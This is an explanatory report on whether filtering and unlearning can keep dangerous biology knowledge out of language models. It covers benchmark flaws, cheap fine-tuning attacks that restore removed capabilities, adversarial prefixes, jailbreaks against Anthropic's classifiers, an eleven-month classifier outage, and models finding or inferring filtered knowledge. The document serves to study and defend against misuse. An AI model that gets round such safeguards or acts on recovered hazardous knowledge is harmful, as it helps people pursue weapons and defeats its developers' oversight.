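EleutherAI found that choosing the longest answer to each of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing. This is probably because question writers add detail to make the correct option strictly true and spend less effort on the wrong ones. Language models use such cues too. When EleutherAI showed three of them the options without the questions, they scored between 50% and 55%.

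A model can therefore score well above chance without seeing the question. This also distorts measurements of a filter's effect. All three models had guessed the answers to the same 405 questions without seeing them. On those questions, EleutherAI's unfiltered model scored 73% and its strong-filter model 49%, a drop of 24 points. On the remaining 868, the drop was only about 9 points, from 43% to 35%. More than half of the strong filter's apparent effect on the full test came from the 405 guessable questions. Some of that effect may still be lost knowledge, since spotting an implausible option takes some knowledge of biology.

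EleutherAI's first repair was to drop those 405 questions. The repair isn't perfect, because a question stayed in if any of the three models guessed wrong. The published scores imply that, without seeing the questions, the three models still averaged about 30% on the remaining ones, which is close enough to chance for most purposes. A different model might find patterns these three missed.

The other repair is the cloze version, which hides the options and scores each answer by how probable the model finds it:

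score(answer) = (1 ÷ number of tokens) × Σ ln p(token)

Each extra token makes a sentence less probable, so short answers would have an advantage without the division by length. EleutherAI had to exclude 197 questions that make no sense without visible options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, leaving 1,076.

Repairing the test lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 72% to 65% when the guessable questions were removed, and to 46% on the cloze version. None of these scores is an exact measure of the model's knowledge. The cloze version, for example, can understate it, because a model that knows the answer might word it differently.

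Whether unlearning appears to have worked can depend on the test format. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) put an adversarial prefix in front of the biology questions for an unlearned model. The model scored 53.9% when graded on which letter, A to D, it gave the highest probability, but 26.3% when graded on the answers it wrote out. After fine-tuning, accuracy by letter returned to the original model's level, but accuracy on written answers often did not.

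Feng and colleagues recommend publishing results for every test format side by side. Someone judging a claim that a model lacks certain knowledge should start from the highest score, since a model that really lacks it should do badly in every format. The developer can still argue that the format with the highest score lets a model do well without the knowledge. That is easy to check if there is a model that certainly never learned the subject, because it should also score well in that format if the developer is right.

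### Knowing facts and helping someone

WMDP uses four-option questions to test knowledge related to dangerous biology. EleutherAI says the benchmark does not measure the ability to help with an attack. That ability may also depend on interpreting images or using tools over many steps, which four-option questions do not test.

A test of real assistance would compare people. Some would attempt a harmless stand-in task with the model, and others would attempt it with only the resources they already have, such as a search engine. The result of interest is

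added help = success rate with the model − success rate without it

A knowledge score can overstate or understate how much a model adds to what its user could do alone. A model might know many facts that its user could look up in a minute, and so add little. A model that scores no better than chance might still add a lot by working from papers it finds, a possibility that now worries O'Brien.

A low WMDP score is much stronger evidence that a filter worked than that the model is safe to release. Studies with people are slower and more expensive, and their results apply to the participants and tools of the time, so a developer will probably use knowledge tests like WMDP to compare filters and save the human studies for the final model.

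### Did fine-tuning restore the knowledge or teach it?

Fine-tuning a model on virology papers may uncover knowledge that was hidden in its weights or teach it that knowledge anew. An attacker can use the knowledge either way, but the difference matters for judging a developer's claim to have removed it and for predicting what an attack with fewer resources could do.

The number of training steps it takes to bring the knowledge back does not settle whether it had been removed. Deeb and Roger object that there is usually no baseline for comparison. If the knowledge returns after 500 steps, nobody knows how many steps a model without the knowledge would have needed. Hu and colleagues tried to avoid re-teaching the knowledge by requiring that the training text give no direct information about the test questions.

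That precaution can fail. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model, on between 100 and 500 multiple-choice questions based on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors, and then tested it on held-out questions. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU was written, so it could not have known anything about these authors, and the training questions were not supposed to help with the held-out ones. Its accuracy on the held-out questions still rose significantly, evidently because the questions shared patterns that revealed some of the answers.

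An adversarial prompt might also carry information into a model. Feng and colleagues made a rough estimate for an earlier attack that had reached nearly 55% on the WMDP biology questions with a prefix of 100 tokens. Picking one of four options takes 2 bits of information, and the model's vocabulary had about 32,000 tokens:

needed: 1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits

available: 100 tokens × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

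The prefix was, in principle, large enough to hold all the answers. But the original researchers had built it using fewer than ten examples, so it is hard to see how the other answers would have got in. A further experiment by Feng and colleagues is more persuasive. They trained a model on the test questions until it had memorised them, then used that model to find a prefix. When they put this prefix in front of the same questions for the original model, which had not memorised them, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prefix may have carried some knowledge across, or just made the model better at exploiting the answer options.

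The unlearning methods still fail after accounting for these problems. The RMU model that Łucki and colleagues tested scored above 60% again after training on a handful of harmless samples. That training could perhaps have taught the model to choose the longest answer, but doing so would score only 46%.

Deeb and Roger's test with held-out facts gives a cleaner answer, especially alongside a never-trained control. They ran the same retraining on a model that had never seen their invented birthdays. Its best score on the held-out ones was 31.2%, against 25% for guessing. The model in which they had hidden the birthdays did far better:

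| Model | Held-out birthdays after retraining on the others |
|---|---|
| Never learned any of the birthdays | 31% at best |
| Learned them, then hid them | 83% |

Both models had the same chance to learn from the format of the questions, so the gap of about 52 points has to come from what was already in the weights. A tester can turn the comparison into a rough share of the knowledge that survived:

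share surviving = (treated − control) ÷ (original − control)

Here each term is a model's accuracy on the held-out facts after the same retraining. Using the 98% that the model scored before unlearning as the original's accuracy gives a share of (83 − 31) ÷ (98 − 31), or about 78%. If unlearning had erased the birthdays, the treated model would have scored about as badly as the control, and the share would be near zero.

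The same test can check a filter. If a filtered model is trained on some forget-domain facts and then correctly answers questions about others that could not be guessed, the filter probably missed the documents that contained those other facts.

A control is easy to arrange for invented birthdays but expensive for virology, because it requires pretraining a second model without that subject. The English-only oracle that Lee and colleagues trained was a small control of this kind. EleutherAI has released its filtered and unfiltered models, so other researchers can compare the two without training their own. A company with one very large model will usually have to run the comparison on smaller versions.

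Passing the held-out test does not prove that the capability is gone. Deeb and Roger note that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering some facts might not uncover the rest. The methods they tested did not seem to do this.

### What it costs to put a capability back

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of EleutherAI's fine-tuning runs would cost about $50 if it trained all the weights. EleutherAI reported using two H200 chips for about 17 hours, which Maiwald and colleagues assume covered all four of its runs. That makes 34 chip-hours, or 8.5 per run on average. Two of the runs trained only a small add-on, which takes less work, so the estimate for a run that trains all the weights is close to 10 chip-hours, priced at $5 each.

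The number of operations gives nearly the same answer. The model has 6.86 billion parameters and the run used 305 million tokens:

6 × 6.86 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.26 × 10¹⁹ operations

At the rate assumed in the protein study, 34% of a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, one chip needs about 10.4 hours for this, which costs $52. EleutherAI's wording could also mean that each run took 17 hours, which would raise the cost to $170. But the chips would then have run at only about 10% of their peak speed, compared with 56% in EleutherAI's pretraining, so $52 is more likely.

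EleutherAI and Maiwald and colleagues appear to disagree about whether fine-tuning can fully restore what filtering removed. EleutherAI describes its filtered models as resistant to up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, after which they still trailed the unfiltered model. Maiwald and colleagues write that it "takes up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps" to recover the lost performance, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100.

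According to EleutherAI's own figures, the 10,000 steps are the length of its longest attack, two passes through the collection of proxy papers. EleutherAI reports no point at which a filtered model caught up, so $50 is the price of an attack that fell short of full recovery. Achieving it with the same settings would cost an unknown amount more. Better settings might lower the cost, since Rosati and colleagues found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear under other conditions. The correction matters for comparing methods, but it should not reassure developers much, because an attacker who needed ten times as much training would still pay only about $500.

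The table separates budgets that restored a capability from budgets that ran out without restoring it. The prices for the protein model and EleutherAI's run are those given above. The other prices come from applying the protein study's formula, with chips at $4 an hour, to each model's size and training data. Where a study counts steps or samples, the price is based on a maximum of 2,048 tokens per sample.

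| Study | Model and protection | Fine-tuning | Chip cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Łucki and colleagues | 7 billion parameters, RMU | 10 samples | Under $0.10 | 92% of lost accuracy restored |
| Deeb and Roger | 8 billion, three unlearning methods | Up to 1,570 steps on 628 questions | Under $3 | At least 88% of original accuracy on held-out facts |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 8 billion, TAR | Mostly 500 steps | Under $25 | Not restored on average |
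| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion, filtering plus loss-raising steps | 2.1 million tokens | About $0.04 | Loss restored |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million, Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million biology tokens, plus other text | About $0.50 for the biology | Loss restored |
| Roland and colleagues | 800 million, GRAM | 0.5 million tokens per subject | Under $0.01 per pass | Not restored |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion, token removal | At most 70 million tokens | Under $3 | Loss restored |
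| EleutherAI | 6.9 billion, document filtering | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | About $50 | Not restored |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion, protein filtering | 3,000–5,000 steps, 0.79–1.31 billion tokens | $47–79 | Loss restored |

The rows can't be used to rank the methods. Selective Gradient Masking looks easy to undo mainly because the model was tiny, and several rows report loss instead of exam scores. The test of GRAM deliberately used little data, to represent an attacker with limited means, and Roland and colleagues expect that more data would partly restore the capability. Comparisons within a study, such as Shilov and colleagues' comparison of masking with RMU, are safer.

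Each price is for a single successful run by someone who already has the data. Trying six learning rates, as Deeb and Roger did, would raise EleutherAI's $50 to $300. The data could cost far more. Building the WMDP collections and questions cost over $200,000, and EleutherAI suggests that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help to assemble something comparable.

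These prices are also small for a developer, who has the weights, the deleted documents and plenty of chips. No developer can try every possible attack, but a few well-tuned fine-tuning runs cost almost nothing compared with pretraining. Few developers publish such tests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (August 2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests from before the release. For the others, outsiders have to run the tests themselves, after the weights have been released and can't be recalled.

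## Deciding whether to filter a given model

A developer deciding whether to filter a model's training data has to weigh the harm the filter would prevent against the useful knowledge it would remove. Both depend on the model and the subject being filtered, so a filter that makes sense for one release may not suit another.

### What the decision depends on

The most important consideration is who can get at the weights, because that determines which other safeguards an attacker faces. A filter adds protection only when those other safeguards fail:

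share of attempts the filter stops = share that get past the other safeguards × share of those that the filter defeats

Suppose a filter stops half of the misuse attempts that get past a model's other safeguards. If the developer hosts the model and those safeguards stop 95% of attempts, the filter stops half of the remaining 5%, or 2.5% of the total. If the developer publishes the weights, attackers can remove the other safeguards, and the same filter stops 50%. The real difference is smaller, because anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model to weaken the filter's effect. But the filter still stops far more attempts in the open model, and it hinders science about equally in both cases.

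The developer also has to ask how many people need the knowledge for legitimate work. Few people need expert knowledge of dangerous pathogens, but ordinary programmers use knowledge of security flaws to protect their own software.

Some subjects are much easier than others to separate from related ones. Species labels made viral proteins easy to find, and Rathi and Radford removed much of the medical knowledge from small models while keeping most of the biology. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary of the research on GRAM, says some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. Hacking may be one such capability, since a model can learn a lot about security flaws from ordinary code.

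### When anyone can download the weights

Kyle O'Brien, lead author on *Deep Ignorance*, argued in early 2026 that open-weight models need filtering because they have few other safeguards. He wrote that until someone invents tamper-resistant post-training, little stops an attacker from extracting whatever the weights contain.

Filtering may also hinder legitimate specialists less when the model is open. A virology laboratory can fine-tune the model on its own papers, and the experiments on restoring capabilities suggest that this would take little computing. An attacker with suitable text and some skill can do the same. The filter therefore mainly hinders people who lack the text or the skill, probably including many of the amateurs that developers worry about.

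Filtering is a poor reason to release a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. The developer should fine-tune the filtered model on the missing subject, connect it to a search engine, and test it again. If the model can then seriously help someone cause harm, the developer has to withhold the weights or accept the risk. O'Brien later expressed a similar view, that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models.

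A company that sells access to hosted models can also publish the weights of a filtered model and offer the missing knowledge to vetted users through its own servers.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI has described filtering training data for both open-weight and hosted models. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes the model card (a developer's published description of a model) for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing filters built for GPT-4o, which it offers only as a hosted model.

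OpenAI's statement about the gpt-oss filter gives its purpose and origin but no figures. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI removed 8% of the documents, as EleutherAI's blocklist did, or 0.08%, or how much knowledge of biology the model lost. OpenAI did publish adversarial fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss, which are more informative about the finished model than a description of the filter would be.

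Anthropic has described its data filters only in general terms. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has one sentence on filtering in the training data section, which mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods" such as removing duplicates. The same document has 37 pages on tests for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it applies filters for child sexual abuse material "and other safety filters" to some of its datasets. Its summary of Claude Sonnet 5.5 is similarly general. None of these statements mentions a filter for weapons knowledge, although "other safety filters" could include one.

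Developers often filter for reasons unrelated to dangerous expertise. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026) cites Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models for the removal of duplicates, personal information, and websites with unsafe, adult or low-quality content. Such filters could easily keep a virology paper, which fits none of those categories. Moonshot, a Chinese open-weight developer, has announced a filter that does target a dangerous skill, the removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro.

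Companies have been more open about how dangerous their models might be. EleutherAI collected several such warnings from 2025. Google DeepMind wrote that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might soon reach the company's critical level for helping novices cause harm, and OpenAI, as a precaution, treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. These warnings make it easier to judge how useful a filter would be, but they don't show whether the company used one.

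### The unconfirmed filter on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 protections, which it requires for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but couldn't rule it out.

In an online discussion the following year, one commenter claimed that Anthropic had filtered some weapons-related text out of Opus 4's training data to bring the model below that threshold, and that the result was inconclusive. Anthropic's launch documents don't confirm this. The system card mentions filtering only in general terms. The safeguards plan in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) includes classifiers, monitoring, user vetting and rewards for reporting jailbreaks, but no data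 filter.

Whether or not the claim is true, the system card shows why a filter might struggle to bring a model clearly below the threshold. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only ordinary internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Graders gave the plans these average scores:

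| Help available | Average score | Multiple of the score without Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Every participant made critical errors. Anthropic had decided that the risk would be acceptable if participants using the model scored up to 2.8 times as high as the internet-only group. The internet-only group scored 25%, so the limit was 70%, which is within the margin of error of Opus 4's score. A filter would have to lower that score enough to put 70% outside the margin of error. Participants using Opus 4 also had Claude's research tools, with which they could find some of the facts that a filter had removed.

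Opus 4 improved unevenly over earlier Claude models. It beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, compared with 18 for two earlier models. Yet it did much better than its predecessor on long virology tasks that required planning and design. A narrow filter could produce this pattern by removing facts while leaving the model's other skills intact. The pattern could also be due to chance, since the scores on the knowledge test differ by one question and Anthropic considers the grading unreliable.

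### Why Anthropic decided against relying on filters

Jerry Wei, who works on preventing misuse at Anthropic, explained the company's reasoning in a post on X in early 2026. He began by saying that if filtering left a model knowing little about a dangerous subject, nobody would have to worry about jailbreaks or stolen weights, an advantage few other safeguards offer.

Anthropic looked into filtering for chemical and biological weapons and found that removing only very specific information had relatively small effects on what models could do in those areas. Wei expected this problem to grow as models did more of their own research with tools instead of relying on what they had learned. Anthropic also tried to filter "this kind of data", apparently meaning material that helps models do such research, but this did not give it enough assurance against misuse.

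Broader filters had mixed results. Wei acknowledged that more research might have improved them, but thought success would probably require removing a very wide range of biology and chemistry material. The models would then be much less useful to scientists, and Anthropic was not convinced that the reduced risk would be worth it. It preferred classifiers that monitor a hosted model, because it could adapt them to different threats and update them quickly when someone found a new jailbreak.

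Wei limited his conclusion to this kind of misuse. He thought the balance might differ for subjects with few legitimate uses, and some people have proposed filtering out text about how humans oversee AI systems.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had been more upbeat than Wei about filtering in an experiment published the previous August, but their filter lowered accuracy by only 2.9 percentage points, which Wei could reasonably call a small effect. The standard of success may also have changed. A partial reduction can satisfy a researcher testing whether filtering works at all, but a company that wants to rely on the filter has to show that the model no longer gives significant help.

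The concern about science is substantial, and Anthropic also has a commercial interest in biology. It sells a version of Claude for drug discovery and says it has formed a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation that includes work on vaccines for polio and other diseases. A broad filter would make Claude worse at some of this work. A company with no customers in biology would lose much less by filtering and might reasonably make the opposite choice.

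### O'Brien's questions about the evidence

O'Brien welcomed Wei's post but thought the community needed more evidence before changing its mind about filtering. He asked for several details that Wei had left out:

- How much nearby, legitimate knowledge did the models lose for a given reduction in dangerous capabilities?
- Was the filter a simple list of keywords, or did it have several stages?
- Did Anthropic replace the deleted documents with harmless ones on related subjects?
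- If the models lost useful knowledge, did Anthropic try to restore it with further training on safe data?
- Did the tests resemble textbook questions, or were they longer tasks that experts had designed for AI agents?
- Did Anthropic run all these experiments, or extrapolate from simpler ones?

Whether Anthropic replaced the documents it removed could matter a great deal. O'Brien described replacement as a subtle but important choice in his own project, where adding more general biology in place of the flagged documents prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. If Anthropic deleted documents without replacing them, its models may have lost biology knowledge partly because they were trained on less biology. Better replacement text would then reduce the harm to science without weakening the filter. If Anthropic did replace them and the damage remained, Wei's case is much stronger.

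O'Brien's evidence also has gaps. His models had about 7 billion parameters, and the unfiltered one contained much less knowledge of the subject than a leading commercial model. He argued that filtering can leave a model with a college-level understanding of biology, but he based this on multiple-choice tests, which he acknowledged have many limitations. That level may also be too low for the researchers Anthropic wants to serve.

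The most useful evidence would come from pairs of filtered and unfiltered models at several sizes, tested on realistic tasks as well as exams. O'Brien wrote that the research groups EleutherAI and Geodesic Research wanted to study how filtering changes with scale but lacked the computing power. Anthropic could help by publishing the experiments behind Wei's post. Without them, the post is a credible explanation of one company's decision but weak evidence about how well filtering can work.

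### One model for most users and another for specialists

Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it gives every user the same model, and argues that training a second leading model from scratch for specialists would be too expensive.

O'Brien proposed a way to avoid the second pretraining run. The developer first trains one base model on filtered data and then makes two versions of it:

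1. The general model goes through ordinary post-training. O'Brien thought it could serve more than 99% of users, perhaps with knowledge up to the first year of a PhD.
2. The specialist model starts as a copy of the same base. The developer continues its pretraining on the deleted documents and any other sensitive material, then puts it through post-training as well. Only people who have registered in advance, such as biologists, can use it.

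The extra training could take fairly little computation. If a filter removed 8% of the text, training on that text once would take about 8% as much computation as the original pretraining run. The developer would also have to repeat post-training and safety tests, and would have to run two models. GRAM is designed to achieve a similar result with a single training run, but Anthropic has not used it in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

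The plan works because a filtered model can learn the missing subject later. For the same reason, filters are unreliable in open-weight models. This is less of a problem in a hosted model, because the developer controls both the weights and the deleted documents. The developer would still have to guard the specialist weights as carefully as those of an unfiltered model, and check that late training on a narrow subject doesn't make the model worse at everything else.

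Deciding who counts as a specialist may be harder than training the model. If even 1% of a service's 100 million users qualified, that would be a million people, too many to vet individually. The developer would have to set a stricter limit or rely on universities and employers to vouch for users. Teachers, students and independent researchers might be the first to be denied access.

Anthropic already vets some customers. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifier exemptions for organisations that the company has checked for legitimacy, basic security and a history of following its rules. Anthropic also lets security professionals apply for access to restricted hacking-related abilities in some models. In both cases, the model keeps the knowledge, and Anthropic decides which restrictions to lift for each customer.

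### Classifiers around a hosted model

Anthropic's preferred safeguard is a set of separate language models that read the user's messages and Claude's replies as they appear and block harmful ones. The company calls them Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them from a written set of rules called the constitution. The rules distinguish prohibited uses, clearly harmless uses, and uses that are relevant to the threat but might be legitimate. A language model generates examples of each kind, and the classifiers learn from them. In May 2025, the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

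The main aim is to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions about a subject. Anthropic reasoned that someone trying to build a weapon would need help with many questions over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works only once would be of little use. Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker if a little help is enough.

Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifiers in a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight. They took an estimated 50 hours on average, and each took at least 33. Across the eight questions, answers from successful jailbreaks contained about 70% as many of the expected details as answers from a model with no safeguards, although participants had little reason to keep improving an answer once it passed.

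These results may not fully apply to the system customers use. Anthropic notes that the deployed classifiers are smaller and block fewer harmless requests, which might make them easier to get past, and that attackers will learn from experience. By July 2026, a newer version also used signals from inside the model, and Anthropic reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for it.

Classifiers also restrict scientific work, but a developer can correct them without retraining the main model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company rewrote the rules for its biology classifier with advice from internal and external experts, then retrained the classifier. The new version blocks far fewer harmless biology requests than the one launched with Fable 5, but still generally blocks dual-use research. Correcting a data filter that removed too much would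 require further training of the main model, and perhaps a new pretraining run. This is a strong argument for classifiers when the developer is unsure what to restrict.

Hosting a model also lets its developer detect some attempts to misuse it. Anthropic reported finding attempts between December 2025 and August 2026 to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to the radio station WDBO. The developer of an open-weight model would have no record of such attempts on other people's computers.

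### Eleven months without the classifiers

A classifier protects only the conversations it checks. Between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The company disclosed this in a risk report on 14 August 2026, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

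About 50,000 people had this access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. The vast majority could hold open-ended conversations with the models rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors had vetted the 50,000, but many vendors' checks were too weak to stop someone with harmful intentions. Anthropic concluded that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors before April 2026.

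The cause was a software setting, meant only for internal use, that turned off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious messages. Anthropic therefore had to search the original transcripts. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message a person had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 came from neither.

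The incident provides little evidence about how hard the classifiers are to jailbreak, but it exposes a risk that jailbreak tests miss, which is that somebody may switch the classifiers off. Fifty hours of expert effort to jailbreak a classifier is a good result only if the classifier is running. In the formula above, the share of attempts getting past the classifiers on those platforms was 100%.

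A data filter would still have applied to those 133 million exchanges, because its effect is in the weights and no setting can restore the missing knowledge. How much it would have helped depends on the filter. If Wei is right that narrow filters do little, a narrow one would still have left the contractors with access to a fairly capable model.

For a hosted model, a narrow filter still seems worth having as a second line of defence if tests show that it does little damage to the model's knowledge of legitimate science. Filtering adds so little to the cost of training that even a modest benefit could justify it. A broad filter is much harder to justify while the developer has working classifiers and many customers in biology. The developer of an open-weight model should be willing to give up more of the model's useful knowledge, because it can't rely on a classifier.

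### The same tools in a censor's hands

The same filtering technique that removes knowledge of pathogens can also remove knowledge of a massacre. Ball and Hackemann argue that the methods researchers develop to make AI safe work equally well for governments and companies that want to control information. They rate pretraining filters as the hardest of these methods to misuse, because filtering requires a full training run, but also the one with the deepest effect. A keyword list can remove a particular event from the training data, and a good classifier might remove a whole viewpoint.

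Filtering is already used for censorship. Ball and Hackemann cite a 2024 *Financial Times* investigation that found Chinese AI companies filter out "problematic" information and compile lists of keywords that violate "core socialist values". The Communist Party's official newspaper has built a dataset of approved text for training models. Censorship can also affect models whose developers never intended it. Western models have given censored answers in Simplified Chinese because the state had already censored the Chinese text available for training.

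Filtering could be worse than refusal training for people living under censorship. Ball and Hackemann discuss the view that jailbreaks are "freedom insurance", like the VPNs people use to get around internet blocks. Frank's experiments support part of this view, since most of the censored models he studied still had the censored facts. If developers had kept those facts out of the training data, a jailbreak could not have recovered them.

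Governments can censor AI without filtering, for example by banning foreign models, but a ban is visible, while a user may never notice that a filtered model is missing part of history. Ball and Hackemann also don't want researchers to stop working on safety, because models without safeguards could help criminals and terrorists.

Abandoning research on filtering for safety would not take the basic tool away from censors, who were using keyword lists before most of that research appeared. People can also give a model what a filter removed, by pasting a banned article into the prompt or fine-tuning an open-weight model on banned books. But better classifiers would make censorship more precise, and people in a tightly controlled country may have no access to the banned text.

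Outsiders can't easily distinguish a safety filter from a political one. A company could truthfully say it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods" whether it was removing dangerous material or censoring political views. Ball and Hackemann recommend giving independent auditors access to training data and methods, developing tests for suppressed information, and keeping a variety of competing models available. Developers who filter for safety could make the two much easier to tell apart by publishing the subjects they remove, the rules their classifiers follow, and the share of text they delete. They could give the most sensitive details only to auditors.

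## Why these methods may fail for much more capable systems

A superintelligent system, which nobody has built, would far outperform the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task, including research, planning and persuasion. Filtering, gradient routing and unlearning all try to leave a gap in what a model knows. There are four main arguments that a much more capable system could get around that gap, and some of them already apply, to a degree, to today's models.

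### Looking the answer up

The simplest argument does not require superintelligence:

1. A capable model can find relevant text with a search tool, or a user can paste it in.
2. Using the text takes reading, calculation and planning, which the developer wants the model to keep.
3. Text that teaches the dangerous subject exists somewhere within reach.
4. Therefore, a model that never learned the subject can still act on it.

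EleutherAI's filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt contained the relevant abstract, and Wei expected the problem to grow as models did more of their own research. But EleutherAI's models answered short questions about one abstract at a time. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested models that could run Python code, two of which also reason at length. They used unlearning to suppress 20 textbook algorithms, one at a time, such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. Each resulting model then had to solve programming problems within a time limit based on the speed of the suppressed algorithm. It could submit a solution, read a diagnosis of its mistakes and try again.

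Some prompts gave no hint, some gave the general idea, and some explained the algorithm step by step in plain language. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded:

| Unlearned model | No hint | General idea | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, without long reasoning | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3 4B, with long reasoning | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B, with long reasoning | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

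A search engine could easily return a step-by-step explanation of a textbook algorithm. When the prompt included one, both reasoning models recovered all 20 algorithms at least once, so they still had most of the skill needed to use the algorithms they had lost.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt. Some expertise has never appeared in print, and some is practical skill acquired over years of laboratory work. A developer can also restrict what a hosted model searches, but can't do this for an open-weight model.

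Even if a filter works perfectly, a model with a search tool could still find the missing knowledge, so the developer would also need alignment or monitoring to stop the model from using it. The filter would add nothing if those safeguards always worked, but they sometimes fail when a filter would not. For example, Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its contractor platforms for eleven months.

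### Working the answer out

A model may also be able to deduce the missing fact:

1. Fact C follows from facts A and B.
2. The developer keeps A and B because they have legitimate uses.
3. The model can draw the inference.
4. Therefore, deleting every statement of C does not stop the model from producing C.

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, illustrate this with the Weasley family from the Harry Potter books. Suppose a developer wants a model to forget that Ron and Ginny are siblings. The model still knows the names of both children's parents, and either parent is enough to recover the deleted fact. Each chain of supporting facts is only as strong as its weakest member:

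confidence in a chain = lowest confidence in any fact on it

With some invented figures, the model might hold these facts:

| Fact | Model's confidence |
|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.95 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.90 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.90 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.60 |

The chain through Arthur has a confidence of 0.90 and the chain through Molly 0.60. To bring both below 0.5, for example, the developer has to remove at least one fact from each. Wang and colleagues' method picks the set with the lowest total confidence, on the assumption that removing lower-confidence facts does less damage. Here it would remove the two facts about Ginny, which have a total confidence of 1.5. The model would then have lost three facts instead of one, including who Ginny's parents are. Every further chain that shares no facts with these would require removing at least one more.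 In virology, the supporting facts might be ones that vaccine researchers need.

Wang and colleagues tested this on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters. When they removed only the target facts, the models could still reliably infer them from what remained. Removing supporting facts as well made the forgetting much more thorough. The method must first find the chains of supporting facts by questioning the model and examining its internal activity, and it can miss some.

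*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) states the requirement formally. A method "deeply" unlearns a fact k if

k ∉ Ω(K \ U, R)

where K is everything the model knew, U is what the method removed, R is a set of rules for drawing inferences, and Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts by those rules. The definition depends on R, and a better reasoner has more rules and can follow longer chains. Ω can therefore grow from one model to the next even if the stored facts stay the same, so a deletion that was deep enough for one model may be too shallow for its successor.

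The developer could instead try to remove the model's ability to infer, but removing it entirely would ruin the model. Blocking inference only for A and B would mean teaching the network an arbitrary exception to a general rule. Networks tend to learn general rules, so the block would probably be shallow and easy to undo.

### Can models infer what nobody told them?

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model can learn a fact that isn't stated in any training document. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on distances between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". City 50337 was Paris, but no document identified it, and all the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away. The fine-tuned models still did better than the baseline at naming the city, its country and a typical food, without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5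 on every task the researchers gave to both.

The task was easier than any a filtered model is likely to face. Each hidden city had 5,045 training examples that all used the same label, whereas real hints about a subject removed from the training data would be scattered and inconsistently worded. GPT-3.5 also failed to learn some simple mathematical functions from examples of their inputs and outputs.

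Other early experiments found clearer limits. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) found that models had little success combining facts from their training data, even when the facts appeared side by side, but combined them easily when they were in the prompt. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models could not combine two invented facts learned in fine-tuning without writing out their reasoning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one they already knew. The failure with two invented facts offers limited reassurance about filtering, because the A and B that a filter leaves behind are real facts that the model learned in pretraining.

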